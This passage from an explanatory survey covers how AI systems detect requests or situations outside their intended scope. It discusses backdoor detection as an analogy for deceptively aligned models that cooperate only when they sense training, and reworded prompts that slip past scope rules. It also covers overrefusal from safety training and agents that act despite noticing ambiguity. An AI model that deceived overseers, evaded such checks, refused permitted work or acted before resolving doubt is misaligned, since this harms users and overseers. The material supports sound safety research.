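Decision trees are a more natural case in which detection takes far fewer resources than learning. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about an input, and each answer determines the next question, until the input reaches a leaf, which holds the final answer. The depth of a leaf is the number of questions on the way to it.

Suppose each input is a string of bits set by fair coin tosses, and every question in the tree asks about a different bit. A random input then reaches a given leaf at depth *k* with probability 1/2^*k*. If the tree has 1,000 leaves, the input ends at a leaf of depth 20 or more with probability at most 1,000/2^20, or about 0.1 percent.

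A trigger, by contrast, almost always ends at a deep leaf of the altered tree. Say it reaches depth *k* in the original tree and depth *m* in the altered one. The two paths test at most *k* + *m* bits, so at least a fraction 1/2^(*k* + *m*) of all inputs follow both paths. These inputs reach the same two leaves as the trigger, so the trees give different answers on all of them. If the attacker may change at most one answer in 2^40, roughly one in a trillion, *k* + *m* must be at least 40. A random trigger reaches a depth below 20 in the original tree at least 99.9 percent of the time, and whenever it does, it must reach a depth greater than 20 in the altered tree.

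The defender only has to count the questions and raise an alarm when the count reaches 20. This check will stop at most about one ordinary input in 1,000 and miss at most about one trigger in 1,000. It needs no examples, takes about as long as running the tree once, and never works out the right answer.

The calculation assumes that fair, independent coin tosses set the input bits. In real data, some bits are nearly always the same and others vary together, so a common kind of input may take many questions to classify, and depth would then be a poor sign of rarity. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar alarms would work for some other simple functions, perhaps even without this assumption, but they have not proved it.

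A defender might check a logical formula for a step that receives an unusual combination of inputs, but this equally simple check can fail. In an example that Christiano and colleagues credit to Thomas Read, an altered formula differs from the original on a single input, yet every combination at every step occurs for at least one in eight random inputs.

### From the game to trained models

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an advanced AI system learns to cooperate when it sees subtle signs that it is in training and to stop cooperating when those signs are missing. The original function would correspond to a fully cooperative model, and the trigger to an input on which the deceptive model does not cooperate.

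They acknowledge a flaw in the analogy. The attacker in the game needs a method that works for a randomly chosen trigger, but bad behavior in a trained model would arise from the model's architecture and training data, without that restriction. They are also dissatisfied with defences that relearn the function, because a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive model.

A detector that examines how the model arrives at its answer, as the depth alarm does, might transfer better. If it could identify the mechanism a model uses to conclude that it is in training, it could watch for that mechanism at run time. Christiano and colleagues say there are few examples of such detectors.

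The impossibility result may not transfer well either. The researchers consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce a cryptographically scrambled model, although a trained network may be hard to interpret for more mundane reasons. Developers also have the training data and a record of the training process, which the defender in the game lacks.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) studies backdoors that an attacker plants through the training data. Its main theorem applies only to functions that can be learned efficiently. Christiano and colleagues had already shown that defence is possible for these functions, so the theorem does not affect their impossibility result for richer sets of functions.

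### A filter weaker than its model

Companies that deploy language models often add a separate filter that blocks harmful requests before they reach the model. The filter is a boundary detector, and it is worth adding only if it takes much less compute to run than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a filter weaker than the model it guards cannot be reliable in general.

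There is a proof that, for some models, no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful requests from innocent ones. The proof assumes that some problems take a minimum amount of computing time, whatever method one uses. A model with enough time can then respond to something in a request that the faster filter cannot detect.

They also consider filters that examine the model's answers. In some settings, no efficient filter can separate harmful answers from harmless ones, even with more computing time than the model. This matters when harm is hard to judge, as in their example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

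The first of these theorems would not apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but someone would then have to ensure that the filter itself was aligned, which repeats the regress of detectors. Ball and colleagues add that developers with a trustworthy filter that powerful could use it instead of the model. They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that an aligned system's intelligence "cannot be separated from its judgment".

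That conclusion goes beyond the theorems, which prove that there are models no weaker filter can guard. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but respond that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. In 2016, an attacker exploited a seemingly theoretical flaw in programs on the Ethereum network and stole over 60 million dollars. This is a good reason to take the result seriously, but it does not show how well any existing filter works.

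A filter as powerful as the model it guards may not be entirely redundant. A filter that can only answer "allow" or "block" has fewer ways to cause harm than a model that writes code or sends messages. It may also fail on different inputs.

#### When one side has more computing power

The defender can sometimes win. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) studies classification tasks in which every input has one right answer. One side has *S* units of computing and its opponents have less than about √*S*, so a side with a million units would face opponents with under about a thousand. For every task that is learnable within these limits, either some defence withstands all the weaker attackers or a single attack defeats all the weaker defenders. A defence may answer correctly or flag the inputs as suspicious.

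The defence in their proof uses disagreement between models as a warning, much as Rejectron does. Disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong only when there is a single right answer, and a request to a language model usually has many acceptable answers. Gluch and colleagues construct a task of this kind for which neither a fixed defence nor a universal attack exists when the two sides' budgets are somewhat closer.

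On that task, a defender can still succeed by doing more computation after seeing the input. The task is artificial, but the result suggests that developers should judge a detector by how much time it can spend on a doubtful input as well as by its size at release.

### Does recognition take the same understanding?

Ball and colleagues' conclusion implies that screening a request takes about as much understanding as responding to it properly. The other theorems give this some support. The defender with unlimited computing time recognizes a trigger by predicting the right answer, and Tramèr's robust detector contains enough information to build a robust classifier.

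But all of these results require the detector to accept ordinary inputs. Tramèr counts rejecting an unaltered image as an error, the defender in the backdoor game must accept the original function, and Ball and colleagues' filter must let innocent requests through. The theorems are therefore about detectors that rarely reject ordinary inputs and rarely accept the inputs they are meant to catch.

Tramèr's result weakens only gradually as a detector is allowed more false rejections. If a detector rejected a fifth of ordinary images and was robust on the rest, his construction would still turn it into a classifier robust on four fifths of ordinary images.

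A broad fallback could make a greater difference for the appointment assistant. The practice could send the receptionist every message that mentions the body or how the patient feels. Applying this rule requires some understanding of language but hardly any medical knowledge, and it would catch both the chest pain and the heavy left arm. It would also divert a patient who only wants to move a routine knee appointment. How much medical knowledge the detector needs therefore depends on how many of these unnecessary referrals the practice will accept.

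Even a detector that can identify urgent symptoms does not have to work out the response. But detecting is not much easier than responding when a message closely resembles a booking, because noticing the difference may then be most of the difficulty.

The decision tree is an exception, since its alarm detects triggers without using the right answer. It works because an alteration that affects few inputs makes the tree run an unusual number of checks. But nobody has altered the appointment assistant. If it handles the chest pain message like any other request to reschedule, its internal computation may contain nothing unusual for an alarm to detect.

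### Opponents and accidents

Proving that some input defeats a detector does not show how often such inputs arrive. The medical practice in the earlier example received 20 outside messages a day. Suppose one of them closely resembles a booking, and the detector always misses that one but catches the other 19. Its false acceptance rate is then 5 percent, half the rate assumed before, even though it misses every message of the hardest kind. Whether 5 percent is good enough depends on what the missed messages contain.

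Scale can make rare accidents routine. If one message in a million is dangerous but looks ordinary, the practice, at 1,000 messages a day, would go nearly three years on average before receiving one. A service that handles ten million messages a day would receive about ten every day.

An error rate measured on ordinary traffic is a poor guide when an opponent chooses the inputs. A person who finds one request that gets past the filter can send it again or tell other people about it, so wording that never occurred in the test data may become common within a day. PQ learning tolerates deployment inputs chosen by an opponent, but only if the learner can examine a sample of them before it answers.

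The theorems therefore matter most for systems that take requests from anonymous users, and for models that might be deceptive. They matter less for a camera that inspects welds, because the parts do not change in response to the detector. Even for a public chatbot, the only way to find out how often its filter misses disguised requests is to measure it.

Developers can also restrict who chooses the inputs. The practice could accept messages only from registered patients who have logged in, and limit how many each can send. This would keep out most people with a reason to probe the assistant, and the software can enforce this edge without judging what a message means. The patient with chest pain is registered and has sent only one message, so her message would still reach the assistant.

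## How well do language models recognize requests outside their scope?

When a developer's written instructions limit a language model to a narrow job, the model itself usually has to check whether each request falls within that job before it answers. Several groups have measured how well models do this by giving them such instructions and then asking unrelated questions.

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, wrote instructions for 21 single-purpose assistants. One of them, BankHelper, explains how to check a balance or activate a card. Its instructions list what it may and may not do, show examples of correct refusals and supply a sentence for declining anything else. The researchers tested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and six closed ones. In English, each assistant received three sets of questions:

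- 50 questions about its own job, all of which three people had agreed were in scope.
- 3,351 plain exam questions on unrelated subjects such as astronomy and law, from a standard collection called MMLU.
- The same 3,351 questions after another language model had reworded them to resemble the assistant's usual work.

This test concerns purpose, one of the four possible targets for a detector. The exam questions are harmless and the models can answer most of them correctly, but answering them is not part of the job. The table gives results in percent for four open-weight models, with sizes in billions of parameters, and four closed models.

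| Model | Own questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Reworded off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.32 | 80.42 | 35.82 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 |
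| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 |

Across the 12 open-weight models in the main comparison, the average miss rate was about 30 percent for plain questions and 74 percent for reworded ones. The paper's introduction gives 12.24 and 70.72 percent, but its results table shows that 12.24 percent is the miss rate of only three large models on plain questions, and 70.72 is the percentage-point drop in those models' refusal rate after rewording, from 87.76 to 17.04 percent.

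Lei and colleagues also combine acceptance and refusal into a single score. Mistral and Qwen-3 score similarly, at 79.96 and 77.77, but Mistral refuses more than a quarter of legitimate questions and Qwen-3 answers most of the disguised off-topic ones. A medical practice choosing between them would need the separate rates. One of the 21 assistants, MediScheduler, resembles the practice's own. In a small sample, a model called Ministral refused 86 percent of plain off-topic questions in that role and none of the reworded ones.

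### The same question in other words

A model that refuses a plain astronomy question but answers it inside a banking scenario has failed to apply the same rule to new wording. A language model that compared the plain and reworded versions of such questions judged their content to be the same in 98.55 percent of cases. BankHelper's instructions also require it to discard off-topic requests bundled with banking questions. The correct verdict is therefore the same for both versions, and a detector that changes its verdict is relying partly on the surrounding text. The image detectors that Yang and colleagues tested similarly reacted more to a picture's style than to its subject.

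Translating the questions also changed the refusal rate. Qwen-3 (235B) refused 28.70 percent of the reworded out-of-scope questions in English, 39.62 percent in Chinese and 61.57 percent in Hindi, while accepting at least 97 percent of in-scope questions in each language.

But resemblance may not explain the whole gap. The reworded questions also pressed the assistant not to refuse, so a model could have recognized a question as off-topic and answered it anyway. The test can't distinguish this from a failure to recognize the question as off-topic. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused far more of the reworded questions than of the plain ones, perhaps because the pressure itself served as a warning.

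A model may also be more likely to compare a request with its instructions if it is asked to. *PVDetector* (2026) reports tests of Llama 3.1 (8B), a small model from 2024, in single-purpose roles. In one set of results, it refused 99 percent of questions from the same exam collection, compared with 25.47 percent of the plain questions in Lei and colleagues' test. The assistants' instructions differed between the two tests, but so did the procedure, since the *PVDetector* prompt required the model to begin with an explicit yes or no. The model may be able to make the comparison but often skip it when it can answer directly.

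### Prompting the model to check

Lei and colleagues tried two remedies that each add an instruction after the user's message. The first tells the model to disregard the message for a moment, return to its original instructions and say whether it will respond. The second tells it to restate the question in its shortest form and then decide whether to respond.

The first remedy raised Llama-3.3's refusal rate on reworded out-of-scope questions from 4.21 percent to 85.43 percent, and the model still accepted 98.29 percent of in-scope questions. The second remedy raised the refusal rate to only 37.09 percent. GPT-5 improved from 63.35 percent to 73.36 percent with the first remedy and to 74.52 percent with the second.

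Other models began refusing legitimate questions along with the out-of-scope ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller relative of Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused 93.81 percent of reworded questions under the first remedy, up from 37.32 percent, but its acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 96.67 to 56.57 percent. Mistral's acceptance of legitimate questions in Hindi fell to 18.57 percent. A developer would have to test the added instruction on each model and in each language.

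More detail in the original instructions also helped Llama-3.3 refuse plain off-topic questions, but only up to a point. It refused 18.38 percent of them when given only the first of their eight paragraphs, 84.64 percent when given six, and 70.69 percent when given all eight.

One mistake can also lead to others in the same conversation. As a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 normally refused 99.60 percent of plain off-topic questions. After it had answered one reworded off-topic question, it refused only 52.99 percent of the plain ones that followed. Gemma-3 (27B) showed no such drop on plain questions, but its refusal rate on reworded ones fell from 74.16 to 23.28 percent. A false acceptance rate measured on single messages can therefore be too low for a long conversation.

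Lei and colleagues conclude that reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, makes models worse at refusing, but their Qwen-3 results are more mixed. At the five sizes where one model can work with or without reasoning, switching it on reduced refusals of plain questions, from 96.52 to 37.91 percent at 32B, for example. At the two sizes with a separately trained reasoning version, that version did better. At 30B, it refused 93.10 percent of reworded questions, compared with 23.95 percent for the version without reasoning. How developers trained the model to reason may matter more than the reasoning itself.

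### Newer models

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and no one appears to have published a rerun of the test on models released in 2026. The best closed models already did well on it, but Lei and colleagues found further rewordings that led GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to answer a coding question outside their assigned scope. Like the detectors that Tramèr examined, models that handled a fixed set of disguises could still fail on new ones.

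*ScopeBench* (2026), a pilot study published in September, measures whether eight models stay within a stated scope when they act as agents under pressure to reach a goal. They did so in 34.4 to 86.7 percent of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on raw capability and 35.6 points higher on staying in scope. Across all eight models, however, more capable models did not consistently stay in scope more often, and the most capable ones varied widely. An agent can recognize that an action is out of scope and still take it, so these figures do not measure recognition alone.

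*Steering to Say No* (2026) found that written instructions often produced almost no refusals of out-of-scope questions in models that accept both images and text. The paper's method adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. The method produced more refusals than fine-tuning (further training on examples) in 41 of 48 settings.

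### Training a model to one narrow scope

Developers can also train the model on examples of requests to accept and reject. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of doing this on three small models that are now old. In a typical experiment, the model had to accept one kind of task, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and reject everything else. The researchers trained it on 2,048 requests to accept and 2,048 to reject, then tested it on kinds of request that appeared in neither set.

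They compared written instructions with four main kinds of training:

- **Fine-tuning** trains the model to answer accepted requests and to reply "I cannot answer that" to the others.
- **Preference training** shows the model both a proper answer and a refusal for each request, and rewards it for preferring the right one.
- **A probe** is a small separate classifier that reads the unchanged model's activations and decides whether to accept the request.
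- **Circuit Breakers** keeps the activations for accepted requests close to what they were. For rejected requests it pushes them at right angles to their original direction, so that the model can no longer produce a coherent answer.

In one experiment, the number of kinds of request among the rejected examples varied while the total stayed at 2,048. With few kinds, Circuit Breakers handled kinds the model had never seen better than fine-tuning did. With more kinds, fine-tuning improved greatly and gave the best results overall. Because the total was fixed, this gain came from variety. In a separate test of quantity, most methods worked well with as few as 128 examples.

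Another experiment on Mistral 7B shows how little narrow training can transfer. In one version, the model was trained to accept six kinds of language task, such as summarizing and continuing a dialogue, and to reject mathematics and program execution. The other version swapped the accepted and rejected tasks. The unseen requests came from other collections, including general requests such as writing a recipe. The table gives average rejection rates in percent.

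| Method | Language tasks accepted: own requests rejected | Language tasks accepted: unseen kinds rejected | Mathematics and programs accepted: own requests rejected | Mathematics and programs accepted: unseen kinds rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 10 | 42 | 16 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 28 | 0 | 52 |
| Preference training | 1 | 54 | 1 | 78 |
| Circuit Breakers | 10 | 79 | 16 | 96 |
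| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7 | 54 | 26 | 64 |
| Probe | 19 | 91 | 4 | 93 |

In the first version, the fine-tuned model rejected 95 percent of new requests of the kinds it had learned to reject, but only 28 percent of requests of unseen kinds. With written instructions alone, it had rejected 42 percent of requests of unseen kinds. The training seems to have taught it to reject requests for mathematics and programs rather than anything outside its job. A developer who tested only the kinds of request used in training would have concluded that the training had worked.

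Yunis and colleagues also tried narrower scopes, such as only summarizing news. All the trained methods could reject other kinds of summarizing if the training set included them. If it did not, only the probe and the methods based on Circuit Breakers did well. But when the training examples of requests to reject were all other summarizing tasks, Circuit Breakers was very poor at rejecting requests unrelated to summarizing.

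Circuit Breakers also has practical drawbacks. Small changes to the training settings caused large changes in its results, and its "refusals" often consist of one word repeated many times, which would confuse a patient. A developer would need another program to detect the garbled text and replace it with a proper fallback. Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe unless varied examples are hard to get. No method came close to perfect on deliberately misleading prompts.

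These methods fix one scope in advance. Lei and colleagues instead tried to train models to follow whatever scope their instructions described. They fine-tuned two models on 2,000 examples from 10 assistants. The share of plain off-topic questions that one of them, Qwen-3 (4B), refused fell from 59.57 percent to 2.91 percent after fine-tuning. Ten assistants may have been too few for the model to learn a general rule about scopes.

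Training can also make models refuse too much. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports on models trained to refuse harmful political requests. In the strongest configuration, unsafe behavior on broader tests fell from 26.26 to 0.14 percent, but false refusals on the XSTest benchmark rose from 2 to 74 percent. Much of the apparent gain in safety may therefore have come from refusing more requests of every kind. Adding closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests to the training data helped the model distinguish harmful political requests from harmless ones. Its refusal rate fell from 32.94 to 4.16 percent on harmless requests, but only from 91.88 to 87.72 percent on harmful ones.

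*Refusal Steering* (2025) adjusted a model's activations, without further training, to make the model refuse political questions, and found a similar limit. The refusal rate on political questions rose from 25 to 72 percent with only a modest increase in other refusals, but trying to reach 100 percent made the model refuse most general requests as well.

A separate detector that reads the written policy may generalize better. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) describes a small model that judges whether an agent's actions comply with a policy. The researchers trained it on four domains, such as shopping and maps, and tested it on a fifth, rotating through all five. Its accuracy averaged about 93 percent on the domains it was trained on and 90.8 percent on the one left out. It had to learn to compare actions with a policy, which transfers better than recognizing particular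 forbidden topics. But the held-out domains came from the same benchmark, so the result is weaker evidence for how well the model would handle very different policies and agents.

### Using activations and in-domain examples only

Yunis and colleagues' probe needs examples of requests to reject, but such examples are unavailable for situations nobody foresaw. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, built a detector from in-domain text alone. They left the language model unchanged and recorded how it processed that text from layer to layer.

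The method uses sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that convert a layer's activations into a short list of active "features". Many features correspond to a recognizable subject, such as company takeovers or software updates.

1. Run a text through the language model and translate the activations at each layer into features, choosing from about 16,000 per layer.
2. Average each feature's strength over the whole text, discard features that are common in all kinds of text, and keep the ten strongest in each layer.
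3. Using in-domain texts only, estimate *p*(*j* | *i*), the probability that feature *j* is active in the next layer when feature *i* is active in this one.
4. Score a new text by averaging −log *p*(*j* | *i*) over all pairs of active features in neighbouring layers. Unusual pairs have low probabilities and so produce a high score, which marks the text as outside.

Shaheen and Mendelson tested this on two sizes of the Gemma 2 model. In one experiment, they treated one of four news categories as the domain and the other three as outside it. They scored the detector with the ranking measure Yang and colleagues used for images, on which guessing scores 0.5. With the smaller model, the scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.98 depending on the category. An established method, which compares the model before and after fine-tuning on the domain, scored between 0.73 and 0.82.

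Some of the detector's apparent mistakes are arguably correct. When the domain was business news, the technology articles it accepted most confidently were mainly about technology companies' earnings. The dataset gives each article only one label, but a reader might reasonably classify these as both business and technology.

Results were much worse on CLINC150, a collection of short user requests in which 150 specific intents count as in scope. The smaller model scored 0.74 and the larger one 0.84, compared with 0.87 and 0.85 for the established method. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to the features being coarser than the distinctions in the data. When many intents activate the same broad features, the model's internal paths for those intents look alike.

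The appointment assistant would probably face the same problem, since a request to move a booking differs by only one detail from a request to move it because of chest pain. Averaging over the whole message could also dilute a feature for symptoms that was active for only half a sentence. Nobody appears to have tested this method on such messages.

### A default response of "can't answer"

Some language models also have an internal mechanism for detecting a different limit, that of their own knowledge. Anthropic described one in 2025 after tracing which features in its model Claude activate or suppress others. When someone asks a factual question about a person or thing, Claude's default is to respond that it can't answer. Features that activate for familiar names suppress this default and let Claude answer, but if the name is unfamiliar, the default remains.

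The mechanism misfires when a name is familiar enough to suppress the default but the model lacks the fact in question. Recognizing a scientist's name is evidence that the model knows something about her, but it may still not know her date of birth. In that case, it produces a plausible answer in the same confident tone as a correct one. Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* links such misfires to hallucinations, or invented facts.

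Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), working outside Anthropic, found similar signals in Gemma 2. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, they identified some features that are active for names the model knows and others that are active for names it doesn't. Strengthening the "unknown" features made the smaller Gemma 2 model refuse almost every question, including one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" features reduced refusals only slightly on average, but in one example it led the model to invent an answer. The researchers also tried random features for comparison. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation because they change one signal and observe the result.

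The evidence covers only a few models, and newer ones may work differently. *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, a set of notes on Anthropic's paper, reports that the paper studied Claude 3.5 Haiku and that its tracing method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts.

The mechanism makes the model refuse unless it recognizes a name. Whether it recognizes a name depends on what the model knows, which has little to do with the developer's envelope. A request for a poem about the sea contains nothing unfamiliar, and neither does a message about Thursday's appointment and chest pain, so the default would give the assistant no reason to stop in either case.

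Anthropic's paper also describes a general feature for harmful requests, which seems to form during fine-tuning by combining features for particular kinds of harm that the model learned earlier. This suggests how a model can learn a broad category from specific cases. It is unknown whether models form a similar feature for "outside my assigned job", but the sharp drop in refusals after rewording suggests that many of the 2025 models had no reliable one.

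### Recognition and behavior on the same inputs

None of these experiments settles whether recognizing the edge of a deployment envelope is easier than behaving well beyond it. To test that directly, researchers would have to measure both on the same unfamiliar inputs, and no published study of language models appears to have done so.

Lei and colleagues come closest in an appendix, where they measured how accurately five models answered the exam questions before and after the questions were reworded in BankHelper's style. The table shows these accuracies as percentages beside the models' refusal rates.

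| Model | Correct answers, original | Correct answers, reworded | Refusals, plain | Refusals, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 83.5 | 71.3 | 69.73 | 4.21 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 81.4 | 67.4 | 94.22 | 18.21 |
| Mistral (24B) | 80.8 | 68.2 | 99.91 | 76.44 |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 81.8 | 68.8 | 83.74 | 27.75 |
| Qwen-3 (30B) | 85.3 | 70.9 | 81.89 | 23.95 |

After the rewording, accuracy fell by 12 to 14 points and refusals by 23 to 76, so the models' ability to answer declined much less than their ability to tell that they should not answer. This is weak evidence against assuming that recognition is always the easier part. The refusal rates are averages over all 21 assistants, while the accuracy figures come from one. The pressure not to refuse would also reduce refusals without necessarily affecting accuracy. And a banking assistant that correctly answers an exam question is still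 behaving badly, because its instructions tell it to decline.

*ELOQ* (Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that a given news article seems likely to answer but doesn't. The right response is to say that the article lacks the information. Llama 3.3 (70B) did so 70.98 percent of the time with a basic prompt, and 91.97 percent of the time when told to reason step by step and to say if the article gave no answer. With the same change of prompt, the rate for GPT-3.5, an older model, rose from 13.89 to 61.07 percent.

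Peng and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the activations of three models to detect unanswerable questions. Each classifier was more accurate than asking the same model directly, and the classifier for a 3-billion-parameter model was roughly as accurate as asking a 70-billion-parameter model. The activations evidently contained information about which questions were unanswerable that the models did not fully use in their replies. But the classifiers' training questions were generated in the same way as the test questions, so their accuracy does not show how they would handle a new kind of question. The researchers also measured detection on 216 hand-checked questions but measured replies on a separate, much larger set, so the two cannot be compared question by question.

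A direct comparison would need kinds of input that were absent from the training data of both the task model and the detector. People would judge whether each input should go to the fallback and, separately, how good the model's own response was. For the chest pain message, this would mean recording whether the assistant handed it to the receptionist and then, with the handover switched off, what it told the patient.

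## Do agents notice unfamiliar situations, and is stopping safe?

A chatbot that misjudges a message gives one bad reply, but an agent takes a series of actions towards a goal and can continue for hundreds of steps after leaving its envelope. It therefore matters when the agent notices, as well as whether it does.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs from left to right to collect a coin. In the training levels, the coin is always at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, and the agent often ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. The agent had learned a goal that matched the intended one in training but not afterwards, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralization. The problem was not visible in the training results. According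 to Plaut, the agent was collecting the coin about 95 percent of the time by the end of training.

Developers who foresee that the coin might move can train for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could also find coins elsewhere. CoinRun is useful here as a stand-in for changes that developers don't foresee.

### When the agent asks for help

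Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether the agent could notice the moved coin and ask for help. They trained a second agent on levels with moved coins to serve as the expert. At every step, the original agent could either make its own move or ask, and if it asked, it made the expert's move instead. They compared three kinds of rule for when to ask, running each on 1,000 levels:

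- Five rules measured the agent's uncertainty about its next move. One of them, for example, asked whenever the agent gave no move a probability above some threshold.
- Two rules used Deep-SVDD, an established OOD detector. It fits the tightest possible sphere around data from the training levels and treats anything far from the centre as strange. One version looked at the game image and the other at the agent's internal representation of it.
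- A control rule asked at random, with the same probability at every step.

The agent collected more coins under every rule than it did alone, but asking at random clearly beat the five uncertainty rules and did about as well as Deep-SVDD. The recordings may explain why. Under the uncertainty rules, the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin and the level had failed to end. It rarely asked at the coin, which was the only thing that had changed.

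Plaut also summarizes a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), then under submission. In it, the expert kept control for the rest of the level once the agent had asked. The random baseline also differed, deciding at the start of each level whether to ask. Two simple rules did best. MaxProb asked when the agent's most likely move had a low probability, and Heuristic asked with a fixed probability at every step. More sophisticated OOD detectors, including Deep-SVDD, did no better than the random baseline.

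Asking at random at each step did well in both studies, since Heuristic is the rule Trinh and colleagues used as their random control. It works because the chance of having asked grows with time. If the agent asks with probability *q* at each step, the chance that it has asked by step *t* is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*t*. With *q* at 0.5 percent, the chance is 22 percent after 50 steps and 92 percent after 500, so an agent that finishes quickly seldom asks, while one stuck at the wall almost always does. MaxProb probably benefited from the rule change, because a late request is still useful if the expert can then walk back to the coin.

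Neither rule requires the agent to recognize that the coin has moved, and both depend on the wrong goal being harmless. Plaut points out that Heuristic works only because going to the wall does no harm in CoinRun, and he proposes a version in which the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal. An agent that asked only after getting there would ask too late. He also calls the success of all the methods moderate at best. He hypothesizes that moving a small yellow object is a subtler change than those researchers usually test OOD detectors on.

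### What the agent's network leaves out

To check whether a much better rule was possible, Trinh and colleagues also trained two controllers directly on levels with moved coins to choose between the agent's move and the expert's. Both controllers did far better than every other method. Developers could not train this way for a change they had not foreseen, but the result shows how much room there is for improvement.

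One controller took the game image as input. It asked 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other took only the agent's internal representation as input, and it asked less often when the coin was present (6.1 percent) than when it was absent (13.4 percent). It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

The researchers take this as a sign that the agent's network does not represent the coin at all. In training, the coin was always next to the wall, so the agent could succeed by detecting only the wall. If so, a detector that reads the network's internal state would find no information about the coin.

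This is a general risk of building a detector from the task model's own representation. It may be smaller for language models, which learn from text on a very wide range of subjects. For example, Peng and colleagues trained classifiers on models' activations and found information about unanswerable questions that the models' replies did not fully reflect.

### Telling language-model agents to quit

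In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tried simply telling agents that they could stop. They tested 12 language models on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which another language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, door locks and medical records. The user's request in each task is well-meant but leaves out something important.

The researchers ran every task with three sets of instructions. The ordinary instructions did not mention quitting. A second set added that the agent could quit at any time. A third required it to quit if it could not rule out harm from any of its possible actions, or if it lacked the information to act safely. The language model Qwen3-32B then scored each run separately for safety and helpfulness, from 0 to 3.

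The detailed instruction raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Merely offering the option raised safety by 0.17. The effect of the detailed instruction varied widely between models:

| Model | Safety, ordinary | Safety, told when to quit | Helpfulness, ordinary | Helpfulness, told when to quit | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.008 | 2.223 | 1.049 | 1.034 | 72.22% |
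| GPT-4o | 0.894 | 1.866 | 1.164 | 0.852 | 57.64% |
| GPT-5 | 1.783 | 2.113 | 1.963 | 1.907 | 11.81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.847 | 1.135 | 1.056 | 1.119 | 18.75% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.450 | 0.410 | 0.779 | 0.813 | 0.00% |

An agent can notice a problem and still not stop. In one example, a user asked an agent to send all his Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses. When given the option to quit, the agent noted the ambiguity but sent the money to the first address anyway. When given the detailed instruction, it stopped and asked which address to use.

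The study lacks a control that would show whether quitting itself made the difference. Plaut, one of its authors, acknowledges that a prompt telling the agent to be careful, without mentioning quitting, might have worked as well, and says the group plans to test this.

The scoring also favors quitting. The safety score counts only the risky actions an agent takes, so an agent that quit every task immediately would score 3. It is also hard to judge how much quitting reduces helpfulness, because every task in the benchmark contains a trap. An agent that abandons 72 percent of such tasks may be showing good judgment, but the study does not show how many ordinary tasks it would abandon. Most models also scored only about 1 for helpfulness to begin with, so their scores had little room to fall.

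### Tasks in pairs

In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error with paired tasks. In one version of each task, the agent should act. The other version differs in a single detail that makes acting wrong, such as a missing parameter, a broken tool or contradictory records. The agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that decides at random whether to act scores at most 25 percent.

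Of 17 models tested on 263 pairs, the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 percent, and 13 scored below 50 percent. A model's skill at the tasks was largely independent of its skill at recognizing when not to act.

In 97 of the pairs, the agent could discover the reason to stop only by using its tools, so the order of its actions mattered. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, some agents cancelled first, then found no suitable seat and reported the problem. They recognized that they should not have gone ahead, but only after leaving the traveller without a flight.

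These tests concern missing or conflicting information, which is not quite the same as an unfamiliar situation, since a familiar request can still omit a date. But in both cases the agent has to make a similar judgment that what it knows does not justify the next action.

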